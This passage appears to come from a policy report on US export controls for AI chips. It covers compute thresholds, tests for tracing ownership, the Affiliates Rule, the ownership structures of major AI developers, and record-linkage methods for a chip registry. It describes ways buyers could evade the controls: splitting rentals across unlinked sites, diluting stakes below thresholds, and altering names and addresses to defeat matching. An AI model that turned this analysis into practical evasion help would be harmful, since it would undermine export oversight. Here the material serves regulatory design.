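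The American exemption depends on reports, which Stan notes are due monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. From these reports and the licence applications, BIS should learn about most lawful deliveries of advanced chips to the five countries. If the reports name each recipient, its parent, the site and the number of chips, they could become the start of a chip registry. However, the registry would cover only the five countries, and it would record deliveries but not who later rented the chips.

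Chip factories also have to check ownership. US rules presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show this, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is located. Ownership can therefore matter when a factory makes a chip, when a seller exports it and when a data centre rents it out.

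### What a seller has to find out

The rule's licence test for data-centre sales applies when a seller has "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignored or avoided the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by never asking who will use the chips. But a seller that asks sensible questions and receives convincing forged papers may not have had knowledge, and the chips could leave without a licence.

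BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places. Its summary of the rule gives no minimum percentage for this inquiry, unlike the 2024 cloud proposal, which used a 25 percent test. A 10 percent Chinese shareholder could therefore be worth investigating, even though a stake that small would not make it a parent. The licence test is narrower because it concerns where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

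In the invented example, suppose that Osier, the holding company that owns most of Quillon and all of Fennel, has its headquarters in Macau. Even before November, the reseller that sold 30,000 chips to Fennel would have needed a licence, because Fennel's ultimate parent was in Macau. Harrow, a cloud provider with no tie to the group, could then have rented 35,000 chips to Quillon without a licence, but would need one under the new rule.

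Suppose instead that Osier's headquarters is in Dublin and that Vera Lind, the investor behind it, lives in China. Due diligence should uncover Lind if the lawyer who holds the shares admits to being a nominee. But on a literal reading, the sale and the rental need no licence, because Lind is a person, not a parent company, and the company at the top of the chain is in Ireland. BIS might reply that the group's real headquarters is wherever Lind runs it from, whatever its official address, so a careful seller would ask BIS before shipping.

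The example means that a linked registry needs separate fields for the ultimate parent and the beneficial owner. They matter for different legal questions, and a change to either can change what a seller must do.

### The threshold in chips

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure of speed. For a single chip, it is the top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

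989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At eight chips per server, that is 95 servers, which would draw roughly one megawatt. Nvidia's newer B200 chip has about 36,000 TPP, so around 330 of them would reach the threshold. As chips become faster, a customer will need fewer of them to reach the threshold unless BIS raises it.

This is a low threshold by the standards of frontier AI. President Biden's order required reports only on computing clusters of around 100,000 H100s or more. The Diffusion Rule, which much of the industry considered strict, had an exception for small quantities that let a single recipient receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That was more than twice the new threshold, although it limited yearly deliveries, not the capacity a customer rents. Garcia Herrero judges that the new threshold covers almost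 any AI data centre.

A customer renting 760 H100s has far too few chips to train a frontier model, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take well over a decade. But BIS is also concerned with running advanced models, and a customer with a few hundred chips can do useful work with a model that someone else has trained.

A threshold in TPP is easier to apply than one based on the total number of operations, as Egan and Heim proposed. TPP does not depend on how long the rental lasts, so the provider can calculate it when signing the contract by multiplying the number of chips by their rating. The disadvantage is that a customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one who rents 700 for three years does not, despite using far more compute.

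### One group and three providers

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm urges companies to comment on how BIS adds up the compute, and suggests that operators with several sites consider whether BIS might count those sites together. How BIS adds up the compute matters most when a customer belongs to a larger group.

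Suppose a company called Sorrel, headquartered in Macau, owns subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan and Canada. Each subsidiary rents 5,000,000 TPP, or about 316 H100s, from a different provider, and the three sites have no links to one another. Each provider checks its customer honestly and carefully and learns that Sorrel is the ultimate parent. But each service is well below 12,000,000 TPP, so none of the providers needs a licence.

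Together, however, the subsidiaries are renting 15,000,000 TPP, which is 25 percent above the threshold. No provider can see this total, because each knows only its own contract. BIS can't see it either, since the providers have no reason to apply for licences. To calculate it, an official would need a record from each provider giving the customer, its ultimate parent, the amount of TPP and the rental dates. The official could then group the records by ultimate parent and add up the rentals that overlap.

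Finding the group's total would not be enough to stop the service. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, unlinked sites count separately, so Sorrel's group could stay within the law even if one provider owned all three sites and knew the total. BIS would have to change the rule to count a whole group's use. But providers could not comply with such a rule on their own, because none could tell whether its 5,000,000 TPP took the group over the threshold. They would have to ask a central office before signing a contract, or at least report the contract to one.

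Splitting use to stay below the threshold is more useful to a group with many modest jobs than to one attempting a frontier training run. Sorrel's subsidiaries could easily run separate experiments, or serve different groups of users, at unconnected sites. Training one large model across sites is harder because the chips constantly exchange results. Sorrel would need about 80 sites to assemble the 60,000 H100s in Heim and colleagues' estimate for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP while keeping each site below the threshold. Connecting those sites for a single training run might also turn them into linked data centres.

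To get the right total, an official would also need all three providers to trace their customers to the same company. If the Japanese provider stopped at an intermediate holding company in Singapore, the official would find 10,000,000 TPP under Sorrel's name and 5,000,000 under what looked like an unrelated company, both below the threshold.

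## How is an owner traced through a chain of companies?

Sorrel, the invented Macau group, is easy to trace if each company in the chain owns all of the next. A provider only has to check who owns the holding company in Singapore. Part-owners make tracing harder. Two officials can agree on every percentage in a chain but disagree about who owns the company at the bottom, because different laws use different tests.

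### Multiplying shares or following the majority

Suppose a firm on a US trade blacklist owns 60 percent of company A. A owns 60 percent of company B, and B owns 60 percent of a company that wants to buy AI chips. Unconnected investors own the rest of each company.

One test multiplies the shares down the chain:

0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.216

By this test, the blacklisted firm owns 21.6 percent of the buyer. A register that lists only owners of at least 25 percent would leave it out.

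Another test checks for a majority at each step. The blacklisted firm can outvote everyone else at A, so it decides how A votes its shares in B, and through B it can choose the buyer's directors. The test therefore links the buyer to the blacklisted firm, and would do so for a chain of any length.

Multiplication estimates how much of the buyer's profit would reach the firm if every company paid out all its profits, while the majority test identifies who can give orders. Control should matter more to an overseer worried about where chips end up, since a firm entitled to about a fifth of the profits could decide what happens to all the chips. Multiplication is also easy to exploit, because adding majority-owned companies to the chain lowers the firm's share without reducing its control. With 51 percent at each step, the firm's share would be 13.3 percent after three steps and 6.8 percent after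 four.

The majority test can fail too. If the firm owned 49 percent of A and A owned all of the buyer, multiplying the stakes would give the firm 49 percent of the buyer, but the majority test would trace the buyer only to A. A 49 percent stake is often enough to run a company when thousands of small investors hold the rest and few of them vote.

### Several owners together

If two unrelated blacklisted firms each own 26 percent of the buyer, both appear in a register with a 25 percent threshold, but neither meets the majority test because neither owns more than half. A rule that adds up blacklisted owners' stakes would count 52 percent, enough to catch the buyer if the threshold were 50 percent.

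Four related owners can each hold 24 percent of a buyer, or 96 percent in total, without any of them reaching 25 percent. Whether a test identifies them depends on how they are related. If they are companies and one parent owns 60 percent of each, multiplying the stakes gives the parent 57.6 percent of the buyer (4 × 0.24 × 0.60). The majority test also identifies the parent, provided it combines the stakes of the companies the parent controls.

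If the four are siblings, no chain of shares connects them, so an official would need a rule that treats relatives, or people who have agreed to vote together, as one owner. Under New York's 5 percent threshold for AI developers, a disclosure statement would have to name all four, but the statute does not require it to say whether they are related.

| Who owns the buyer | Multiplied share of at least 25 percent | Majority at each step | Blacklisted owners with 50 percent in total |
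|---|---|---|---|
| One blacklisted firm, through three links of 60 percent | Missed, at 21.6 percent | Caught | Caught, because each link is above 50 percent |
| Two blacklisted firms with 26 percent each | Both caught | Missed | Caught, at 52 percent |
| Four siblings with 24 percent each, none blacklisted | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Four companies with 24 percent each, all 60 percent owned by one blacklisted firm | Caught, at 57.6 percent | Caught, if the test combines the stakes | Caught, at 96 percent |
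| One blacklisted firm with 49 percent and the right to appoint the board | Caught | Missed | Missed |

### Control without a majority of shares

A shareholder with 49 percent, or much less, can run a company if an agreement with the other shareholders lets it appoint most of the directors. A company's charter can have the same effect by giving one class of shares extra votes or the sole right to choose the board. A veto gives less control because its holder can block a sale or the appointment of a new chief executive but cannot order the company to do anything. The threat of a veto can still be useful in bargaining.

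Trusts separate control from benefit. A trustee legally owns the shares and must use them for other people or for a stated purpose. The beneficiaries may receive all the money but have no say in the company, while the person who set up the trust may keep the power to replace the trustee. A register that allows only one name per trust will probably omit someone important.

A company can control another through contracts, without owning any of its shares. Many Chinese internet companies that trade on American exchanges own no shares in the Chinese businesses that hold their operating licences. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own those shares, and contracts pass the votes and profits to the listed company. A shareholder register for the Chinese business would correctly list those citizens, but an official could learn little from it about who controls the business.

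Lenders can also have power over a company. A loan agreement may forbid the borrower to sell assets or change its business without the lender's consent. Borrowers often pledge their shares in a subsidiary as security, so a missed payment can put the subsidiary under the lender's control.

The US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim recommended for compute customers covers several of these arrangements, because its test of "substantial control" includes the power to appoint or remove most of a board. Applying this test is harder than multiplying percentages, because it requires judging whether a particular veto amounts to substantial control. It also requires access to charters, shareholder agreements and loan contracts, many of which are private.

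### The US Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 the United States adopted a rule that adds together owners' stakes and traces them down through chains of companies. Until then, restrictions on a company on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, did not cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS, the export-control agency, listed each one by name. The Daily Signal's *Commerce's 50% Rule Is a National Security Victory*, an opinion article, gives the example of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. BIS listed the parent in 2023 but did not list its subsidiaries until March 2025, and in the meantime they kept acquiring American technology for supercomputers.

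Under the Affiliates Rule, which the Federal Register published on 30 September 2025, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its blacklisted owners if their combined direct and indirect stakes total at least 50 percent. The rule applies to owners on the Entity List, on a separate list of military users and on parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, counted more than 3,000 parties on the first list, 400 on the second and 13,000 on the third.

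BIS adds up the stakes of owners on different lists. If those owners face different export restrictions, the strictest apply. The Treasury has its own 50 percent rule for sanctions, but it generally combines only the stakes of owners under the same type of sanction, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*.

BIS gives the example of two blacklisted companies, A and B, that own 35 and 15 percent of company C. Together they own exactly 50 percent, so C needs the same licences as the more restricted owner, even if that owner holds only the 15 percent. C owns half of D, so the rule covers D too, although multiplying the stakes would give A and B only 25 percent of D between them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*, BIS calculates ownership separately at each level. Once blacklisted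 owners hold 50 percent of a company, the rule treats that company as a blacklisted owner too and counts its stakes in other companies in full.

In the chain of three 60 percent links, the rule would therefore cover A, then B, then the buyer. However, if A in the bureau's example sold one percentage point of C to an outsider, the total would fall to 49 percent, and the rule would cover neither C nor D.

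The method is easy to misread. The US-China Business Council (2025), a trade group for about 270 American companies, misapplied it in a formal comment on the rule. Its example was a buyer owned 30 percent by one blacklisted company and 25 percent by another, with a third blacklisted company owning half of the second. The council reduced the 25 percent to 12.5 and arrived at a total of 42.5 percent, below the threshold. Under BIS's method the total is still 55 percent, because a blacklisted company's stake counts in full whoever owns that company. A small exporter could make the same mistake, which supports the council's request that BIS provide a clear method and more examples.

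### When the seller cannot find the percentage

A seller may know that a customer has a blacklisted owner but be unable to find out how large the owner's stake is. Under the rule, the seller must determine the size of the stake before shipping, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. The application must name the blacklisted owners, describe the seller's research and explain why it failed. If BIS then establishes that the stake is below 50 percent, it returns the application and says that no licence is needed. It may also publish its finding for other exporters.

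The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) confirmed when it announced the rule that it generally presumes it will refuse licences for parties on the Entity List and the military list, so applying for one is risky for the seller. In practice, an unanswered question about ownership will often end the sale.

Liability is strict, so a seller that never learns of a blacklisted owner can still break the rule. The seller's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty. The remote-access rule is more lenient on honest mistakes because it has a knowledge test for chip sales. It also depends on the customer's "ultimate parent", as Morrison Foerster notes, rather than on the combined stakes of blacklisted shareholders. In the bureau's example, C may have no ultimate parent, since neither blacklisted company owns a majority of it.

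The Affiliates Rule is based only on ownership. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS does not apply it to a company that a blacklisted firm controls with less than half the shares. However, BIS treats a significant minority stake, or directors who sit on both boards, as a warning sign that calls for further checks, and it can add such a company to the Entity List by name. The rule also does not apply to American companies, such as a blacklisted firm's subsidiary in Texas.

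### The dispute over the rule

Supporters see the rule as a way to stop firms from escaping a blacklist by setting up new companies. A firm can incorporate a subsidiary faster than BIS can investigate and list one, and BIS said that listing them one by one had taken substantial effort. Senior Republicans welcomed the rule in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration’s Closure of BIS Loophole* (2025), where Representative Keith Self also promoted the STOP Shells Act, a bill that would make the rule permanent. BIS also argued that the extra work should be manageable because exporters already trace owners to comply with the Treasury's 50 percent rule.

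Exporters reply that the Treasury comparison understates the work. The US-China Business Council says the Treasury has its own ownership intelligence, while BIS leaves companies to trace owners in countries that disclose little. The council says the rule directly covers an estimated 20,000 or more Chinese companies. It also says members stopped selling even harmless goods, including medical supplies, because they could not establish who owned the customer. The Semiconductor Industry Association adds that commercial screening services use different data and can disagree about the same buyer. It also warns that authorities in some countries may regard research into a customer's military ties as espionage.

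Both groups have sales at stake, and the forecast from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks much milder. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimates that suspending the rule for a year would save 245 licence applications, about one for every 80 of the council's Chinese companies. The two figures are compatible if most of those companies buy nothing from American suppliers, or if most suppliers would drop a customer instead of applying for a licence they expect BIS to refuse. In the second case, the number of applications would be a poor measure of the rule's cost.

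The US-China Business Council also objects to the test itself. The rule covers a joint venture if two unrelated blacklisted firms own 30 percent each, even though neither controls it. It doesn't cover a venture in which one blacklisted firm owns 49 percent and has special rights to run the business, though chips may be more likely to leak to that firm. The first criticism is weaker because BIS wants to prevent diversion, and two blacklisted owners with 60 percent between them might both welcome the chips even if neither could give orders alone. The second is stronger because a firm that cuts its stake from 51 to 49 percent but keeps its right to appoint the board has almost as much control as before. BIS warns sellers that it is still illegal to supply a company they know is acting as a front for a blacklisted firm, but this applies only if the seller knows.

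The council recommends covering any company in which one blacklisted owner holds at least half the shares or otherwise has control. This would cover the firm with a 49 percent blacklisted owner but no longer cover the venture with two blacklisted owners at 30 percent each. BIS could cover both by adding a control test to the existing rule, though sellers would then have to judge control as well as calculate percentages.

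In requests that bear directly on a linked registry, the council asked BIS to publish a list of companies covered by the rule, with identifiers that screening services could use, and the chip industry asked BIS to help those services agree on a consistent list. Both groups of exporters would still prefer a narrower rule, but if the government wants sellers to act on ownership, they would rather look up an official answer than pay for several private ones that conflict.

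The rule was in force for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). It was due to return a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return to 10 January 2027. China extended the suspension of some of its own trade measures by two months at the same time, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. BIS said it did not consider the public comments when it ordered either suspension. The delays therefore reflect trade negotiations and are not evidence of whether the ownership test works.

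### Developers under a foundation or a trust

The largest AI developers have ownership structures that give these tests trouble even when nobody is hiding anything.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. A shareholder register from that date would show Microsoft with a slightly larger stake than the Foundation, and no shareholder would count as the owner under the majority test. But the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them, so a test based on board appointments would identify the Foundation as the owner.

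The Foundation could also easily drop off a register with a 25 percent threshold. If OpenAI Group issued new shares equal to 5 percent of its existing shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 to about 24.8 percent. It would no longer be on the register but would keep all its power over the board. The Affiliates Rule has the same weakness, because it would not cover a foreign developer that a blacklisted foundation governed through a 26 percent stake.

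The Foundation has no owners to trace, because a non-profit has no shareholders. Its directors control it, so a register has to name them as the people in control, even though they don't own it.

Anthropic said in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares with the right to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust owns practically nothing by any test based on a share of the profits. A shareholder register might record that the trust holds these shares, but an official would have to read the company's charter to learn what rights they carry. Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of other shareholders could change the trust's powers, but it did not say how large, so an outsider could not work out which investors could together overrule the trustees.

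### Investors that also supply the compute

Microsoft is both a large shareholder in OpenAI and one of its largest cloud suppliers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A shareholder register would show Microsoft's stake but not this contract, even though a developer that depends on one supplier for computing power has good reason to consider that supplier's wishes.

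How much influence this gives Microsoft is a matter of judgement. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers, examined the partnership for more than a year before concluding in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Chip sellers and cloud providers lack the authority's powers to demand documents, so it would be unrealistic to expect them to settle such a question before each transaction.

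Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. According to court documents obtained by The New York Times in March 2025, Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. Google would not appear on a register with a 25 percent threshold, but it might appear on New York's disclosure statement if the state office decides that non-voting shares count. New York's threshold for listed companies is 50 percent, so a listed developer with the stakes that OpenAI announced in 2025 could file a complete and accurate statement without naming any owner.

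A linked registry would need to record an investor's shareholding and its supply contract separately, because either can end while the other continues. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that developers in partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google had promised to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services. An official with only the list of shareholders would see the investment but not this obligation.

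### A data centre in a company of its own

Developers of large data centres often put each site in a special-purpose company, which exists only to own and finance it. If the project fails, lenders can claim that company's assets but usually not those of its owners. This structure is common in property and energy finance, and it can mean that a data centre's owner is not its user.

Meta used such a structure for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana that it valued at about $27 billion when it announced the financing in October 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta kept 20 percent. Meta rents the whole site on four-year leases with options to extend, and it manages the construction and the property. Meta also guaranteed investors part of the campus's value if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation.

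Meta's 20 percent stake is below a 25 percent threshold, and both the majority test and the Affiliates Rule's arithmetic trace ownership to the Blue Owl funds. Meta still decides what computing happens in the venture's buildings. The venture owns those buildings and their power and cooling equipment, but not the AI chips. A register of its shareholders would therefore omit the tenant, the guarantee and the owner of the chips. It would also omit the lenders, although bonds paid for most of the project.

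The 80 percent stake has no single obvious owner. Investors such as pension funds and insurers typically supply most of an investment fund's money, while the manager decides how to use it. An official could therefore trace the stake to Blue Owl, which controls it, or to the many savers whose money is invested in it. Either way, the official would miss Meta, which trains models there and is the company to ask about them.

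If the tenant in a similar deal abroad were a blacklisted firm, its 20 percent stake would not bring the venture under the Affiliates Rule. Selling chips directly to the tenant would still require a licence. But if the venture bought the chips and rented them to the tenant, the seller would have to identify the tenant from the lease, because the venture's ownership would be only a warning sign.

A registry could serve officials who apply different tests if it recorded the underlying facts instead of one test's result. An entry like "no owner above 25 percent" is useless to an official who needs to add up stakes of 24 percent. Each entry would have to give every holder's share of the profits and of the votes, say who can appoint or remove directors, and link to any lease, supply contract or loan that gives someone else power over the company's assets. From those facts, one official could calculate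 the buyer's 21.6 percent stake, while another could trace the majority stakes up the chain to the same buyer.

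## How are records about the same company matched?

To follow an owner from one register to the next, an official has to recognise the same company in both. If the providers' bills to Quillon give two versions of its name and no tax number, the official has to judge from names, addresses and any other details in the files. Statisticians have long matched census and medical records this way. They clean the records, group them so that a computer doesn't have to compare every pair, score the pairs, decide which scores count as matches, send doubtful pairs to a person, and join the matched pairs into clusters.

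### Cleaning and grouping the records

Cleaning removes meaningless differences between records. Software puts all names in the same case, strips punctuation, standardises endings such as "Ltd", and expands abbreviations so that "Labs" and "Laboratories" match. It also splits each address into room, building, street and city.

Cleaning company names too much creates false matches. The name of a mainland Chinese company begins with the place where it registered, according to Sayari, which sells data on company ownership. Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology and Hangzhou Zhipu Huazhang Technology are separate entries on the US Entity List, but software that dropped place names would treat them as one company.

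Officials also have to know how people fill in a form. American federal contractors must name their ultimate parent when they register, and a company without a parent correctly names itself. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, used a year of contract records to build a test for matching methods, and found that 86 percent of the companies that filled in the parent entry had named themselves. A program that read every entry as an ownership link would mostly link companies to themselves.

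The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Gupta's 114,230 contractors make 6.5 billion pairs. Software therefore groups records that share something, such as a distinctive word in the name, into blocks, and compares only records in the same block. This cut Gupta's pairs to 1.5 million.

Two records get a score only if they share a block, so most systems block in several ways. OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources into one database, uses fragments of names as well as passport, tax and phone numbers (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, *OpenSanctions Pairs*, 2026). Name fragments help because a misspelt name still shares most of them with the correct one.

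A registry of large compute customers might not need blocks to match its own records, because two thousand customers make only about two million pairs, and a computer can compare them all. Matching the same customers to a national register of five million companies would take ten billion comparisons.

### Scoring a pair

The usual way to score a pair dates from 1969. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, worked it out at Canada's national statistics bureau, and *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, calls it the most widely used approach. It gives each field two probabilities:

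- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same party.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees when they belong to different parties.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software Splink, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors and house moves lower m. A field with few possible values, such as country, has a high u.

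Each field then adds a weight to the pair's score:

agreement adds log₂(m/u)

disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

Because the weights are logarithms to base 2, each point doubles the odds that the records match. A missing field adds nothing to the score. Fellegi and Sunter's rule ranks pairs by these weights without an estimate of how common matches are. Splink adds this estimate, as the prior odds, to turn the score into a probability.

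Suppose an official compares Harrow's record of Quillon with an entry in a large company register, and the prior odds of a match are one in a million, or −19.93 points. The values of m and u below are invented but plausible.

| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.81 | −3.32 |
| Address | 0.70 | 0.0005 | +10.45 | −1.74 |
| Country | 0.95 | 0.10 | +3.25 | −4.17 |

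If all three fields agree:

−19.93 + 9.81 + 10.45 + 3.25 = 3.58

The odds are 2^3.58, or about 12 to 1, so the probability of a match is about 92 percent. If Quillon has moved and only the address differs:

−19.93 + 9.81 − 1.74 + 3.25 = −8.61

The probability of a match is now about 0.3 percent. The address mismatch subtracts only 1.74 points, because companies often move. Most of the fall comes from losing the 10.45 points that a shared address would have added. Without those points, a common name and country are not enough to pick one company out of a million.

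The result also depends heavily on the prior odds. If the official compared Harrow's record only with other customers renting thousands of chips, the prior odds might be one in a thousand, and the company that had moved would score 72 percent. That score would be too high if many large customers came from the same country, since a shared country would then be weaker evidence. With a u of 0.5 for country, the score falls to 34 percent. Even so, matching against a small registry of likely companies is much easier than searching through every company in a country.

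Fellegi and Sunter suggested two ways to find m and u. The first uses outside knowledge, such as how common each surname is and how often clerks misspell names. It also gives a rare name more weight than a common one. The second counts how often fields agree across the two files and calculates m and u from those counts. It doesn't need pairs that a person has already judged, but it needs large files and at least three fields whose errors are unrelated. A registry with a few hundred companies would probably be too small, so its staff would have to judge a sample of pairs by hand or borrow estimates from a bigger register.

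### Thresholds, reviewers and clusters

Fellegi and Sunter ranked pairs of records and set two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person checks the possible links in between. They proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, their ranking leaves the fewest pairs to check. This mattered to them because manual checking was expensive, and they doubted that linkage was worth doing if many pairs needed checking.

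The choice of thresholds is still subjective, and analysts often base it on a manual review of pairs (*Analysis of Linked Files*, 2024). The right threshold depends on what will happen to the company. An official might telephone Quillon on weaker evidence than would justify a fine. OpenSanctions sets a low threshold because it would rather have its analysts reject many wrong pairs than miss a sanctioned person.

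Suppose the official has the software accept pairs that score above 99 percent and reject those below 10 percent. A person would check the pair that scored 92 percent, but the software would reject the pair for the company that had moved, and no one would review it. That pair scored 0.3 percent, and lowering the bottom threshold enough to include it would create a lot of work, because reviewers would reject about 390 pairs with that score for every one they accepted.

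Computers now do much of the work of matching records. *Record Linkage*, a set of slides from Eustat, the Basque statistics office, reports that matching by hand took 3,000 clerks six months. In 1990, when a computer made 75 percent of the matches, 200 clerks needed six weeks.

Reviewers need more than the two records, so OpenSanctions' analysts, who see them side by side, can also consult other public sources. They log each decision so that a colleague can revisit it. Gupta tried to replace this judgement with a rule that rejected families of companies whose names had nothing in common with their declared parent's. The rule correctly rejected a moving company listed as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses, but it also rejected the Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, whose subsidiaries are genuine. Gupta ended up checking 28 large families by hand and removing eight.

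Finally, the software has to group matched pairs into clusters. The simplest rule puts two records in the same cluster if any chain of matches connects them. This could link Quillon's records even though the company moved. If the company register keeps both Quillon's old and new addresses, Harrow's record can match the old address and Fennel's the new one, which puts all three records in the same cluster.

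Chains spread errors in the same way, so one false match between Quillon and an unrelated Quillon Laboratories would merge all the records already linked to either company, and an official might then add their computing together. Scoring each pair separately also lets one bill match several companies. A sensible safeguard is to hold back any cluster that contains two different registration numbers from the same country until someone has reviewed it.

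### Why companies are hard to match

The Chinese AI developer Zhipu illustrates several of these difficulties. BIS added the company to the Entity List in January 2025. The Federal Register (2025) gives its name as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology and lists two aliases, "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology". Its shares later traded in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited. In July 2026 it changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to the Hong Kong stock exchange notice *Change of Company English Name* (HKEX, 2026). A chip seller comparing "Z.AI" with the names published in 2025 would find no distinctive word in common.

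The Chinese name did not change, so it would be a better field to match on, but it still needs cleaning. The company's own notice, *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026), uses the traditional characters common in Hong Kong, while Yicai's *智谱：变更公司英文名及英文股份简称，7月17日生效* (2026), a mainland news report, uses simplified ones. Two of the name's fourteen characters differ between the two versions, so software has to convert them to the same script before the names match.

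Mainland Chinese companies register a name only in Chinese and can use any English name they like, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Navigating Risks in Company Names in China-Related Transactions*. Some spell out the sound of the Chinese name, while others translate it word for word or use the English name of a related company in Hong Kong. A few invent a name that belongs to no registered company. People's names vary too. *A Multi-View Approach Based on Naming Behavioral Modeling* (2020) counts four popular systems for writing Chinese names in Latin letters. Since the family name can come first or last, one person's name may be written eight ways.

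Researchers can avoid much of this by using the original characters. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), a study of patents, did so because fewer than one in five Chinese patents had a standardised name in Latin letters. It searches for a distinctive stem, such as 华为 (Huawei), which finds the parent and its subsidiaries together. This works well for a group that uses one brand, but it can miss related companies with other names. The January 2025 rule listed ten companies for advancing China's military through AI research, and only seven have "Zhipu" in their names.

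Addresses help with one of the other three. The Federal Register lists Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent Technology and Beijing Zhipu Future Technology at the same room in Beijing. A shared room is good evidence of a connection when few companies use it, but an agent who sets up companies may register thousands of unrelated ones at a single address. The software should give a match on such an address much less weight, as it would a match on a common surname.

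Even a strong connection does not make two companies the same. Zhong Lun, a law firm, describes a client whose supplier used an English name that matched four Chinese companies, apparently all affiliates. The firm couldn't tell which one had broken the contract, so it sued all four. One admitted to the deal, but it had the least capital and seemed unable to pay. The court eventually held all four liable. An official adding up a group's chips could do so without telling its affiliates apart, but would need to identify the right company to serve a penalty notice.

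Gupta argues that finding companies related by ownership is a different task from finding duplicate records of one company, because often neither record contains the answer. The names HEICO Corp and Blue Aerospace LLC don't show that the first owns the second, but a corporate filing does. Addresses seldom help, since 94 percent of the parent companies in Gupta's data had never received a contract and so had no address in the records. Osier, the invented holding company, would be missing from the compute providers' files for the same reason, and better scoring could not link it to Quillon without an ownership record.

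Mergers and takeovers also complicate matching, because two records can name different owners and both be correct for their dates. In one version of the contractor register, about a quarter of the subsidiary records Gupta retrieved listed more than one parent, and at least one listed nine, because the system added new owners without removing old ones. An official who ignored the dates could attribute this year's chips to a former owner.

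### When someone changes the details on purpose

Fellegi and Sunter assume that fields are independent, both in their errors when two records belong to the same party and in their chance agreements when the records belong to different parties. A mistake in the name, for example, makes a mistake in the address no more likely. The software can therefore simply add the weights. Fellegi and Sunter accepted that real files would depart from this assumption, but believed the method was "quite robust" if the files held enough identifying information.

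They were thinking of clerical errors and ordinary changes, such as a new surname. Someone hiding a company has a reason to change several fields at once. With the values in the Quillon example, accidents would alter the name, address and country together in only 0.15 percent of true matches. A buyer trying to escape a blacklist might do it every time. The score would then be:

−19.93 − 3.32 − 1.74 − 4.17 = −29.16

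That is about one chance in 600 million, far below the official's starting estimate of one in a million. Each false detail has lowered the software's estimate of the chance that the two records match.

The other half of the assumption can fail even when companies are honest. Suppose a group owns Fennel Compute 1 Ltd and Fennel Compute 2 Ltd, separate companies with the same address. If cleaning removes the numbers from their names, all three fields agree and the pair scores 92 percent. The calculation treats the shared name and address as separate coincidences, although common ownership explains both.

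Later versions of the model can allow for fields that vary together, which should help with sister companies. They help less with evasion, because someone who replaces every field leaves no fields that match. An official would need details that are harder to change, such as the payment and login records that the 2024 cloud proposal would have required.

### Registration numbers, scores and language models

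Matching on a registration number avoids most of these difficulties. China gives each mainland company a single 18-character Unified Social Credit Code, which stays the same however the company translates its name. Some American sanctions entries include this code. The US Treasury's online tool, OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, gives it for the blacklisted trader Qingdao Zhongrongtong, so a seller can compare it with the code on a customer's business licence. BIS's published entries for the Zhipu companies, however, contained names and addresses but no registration numbers.

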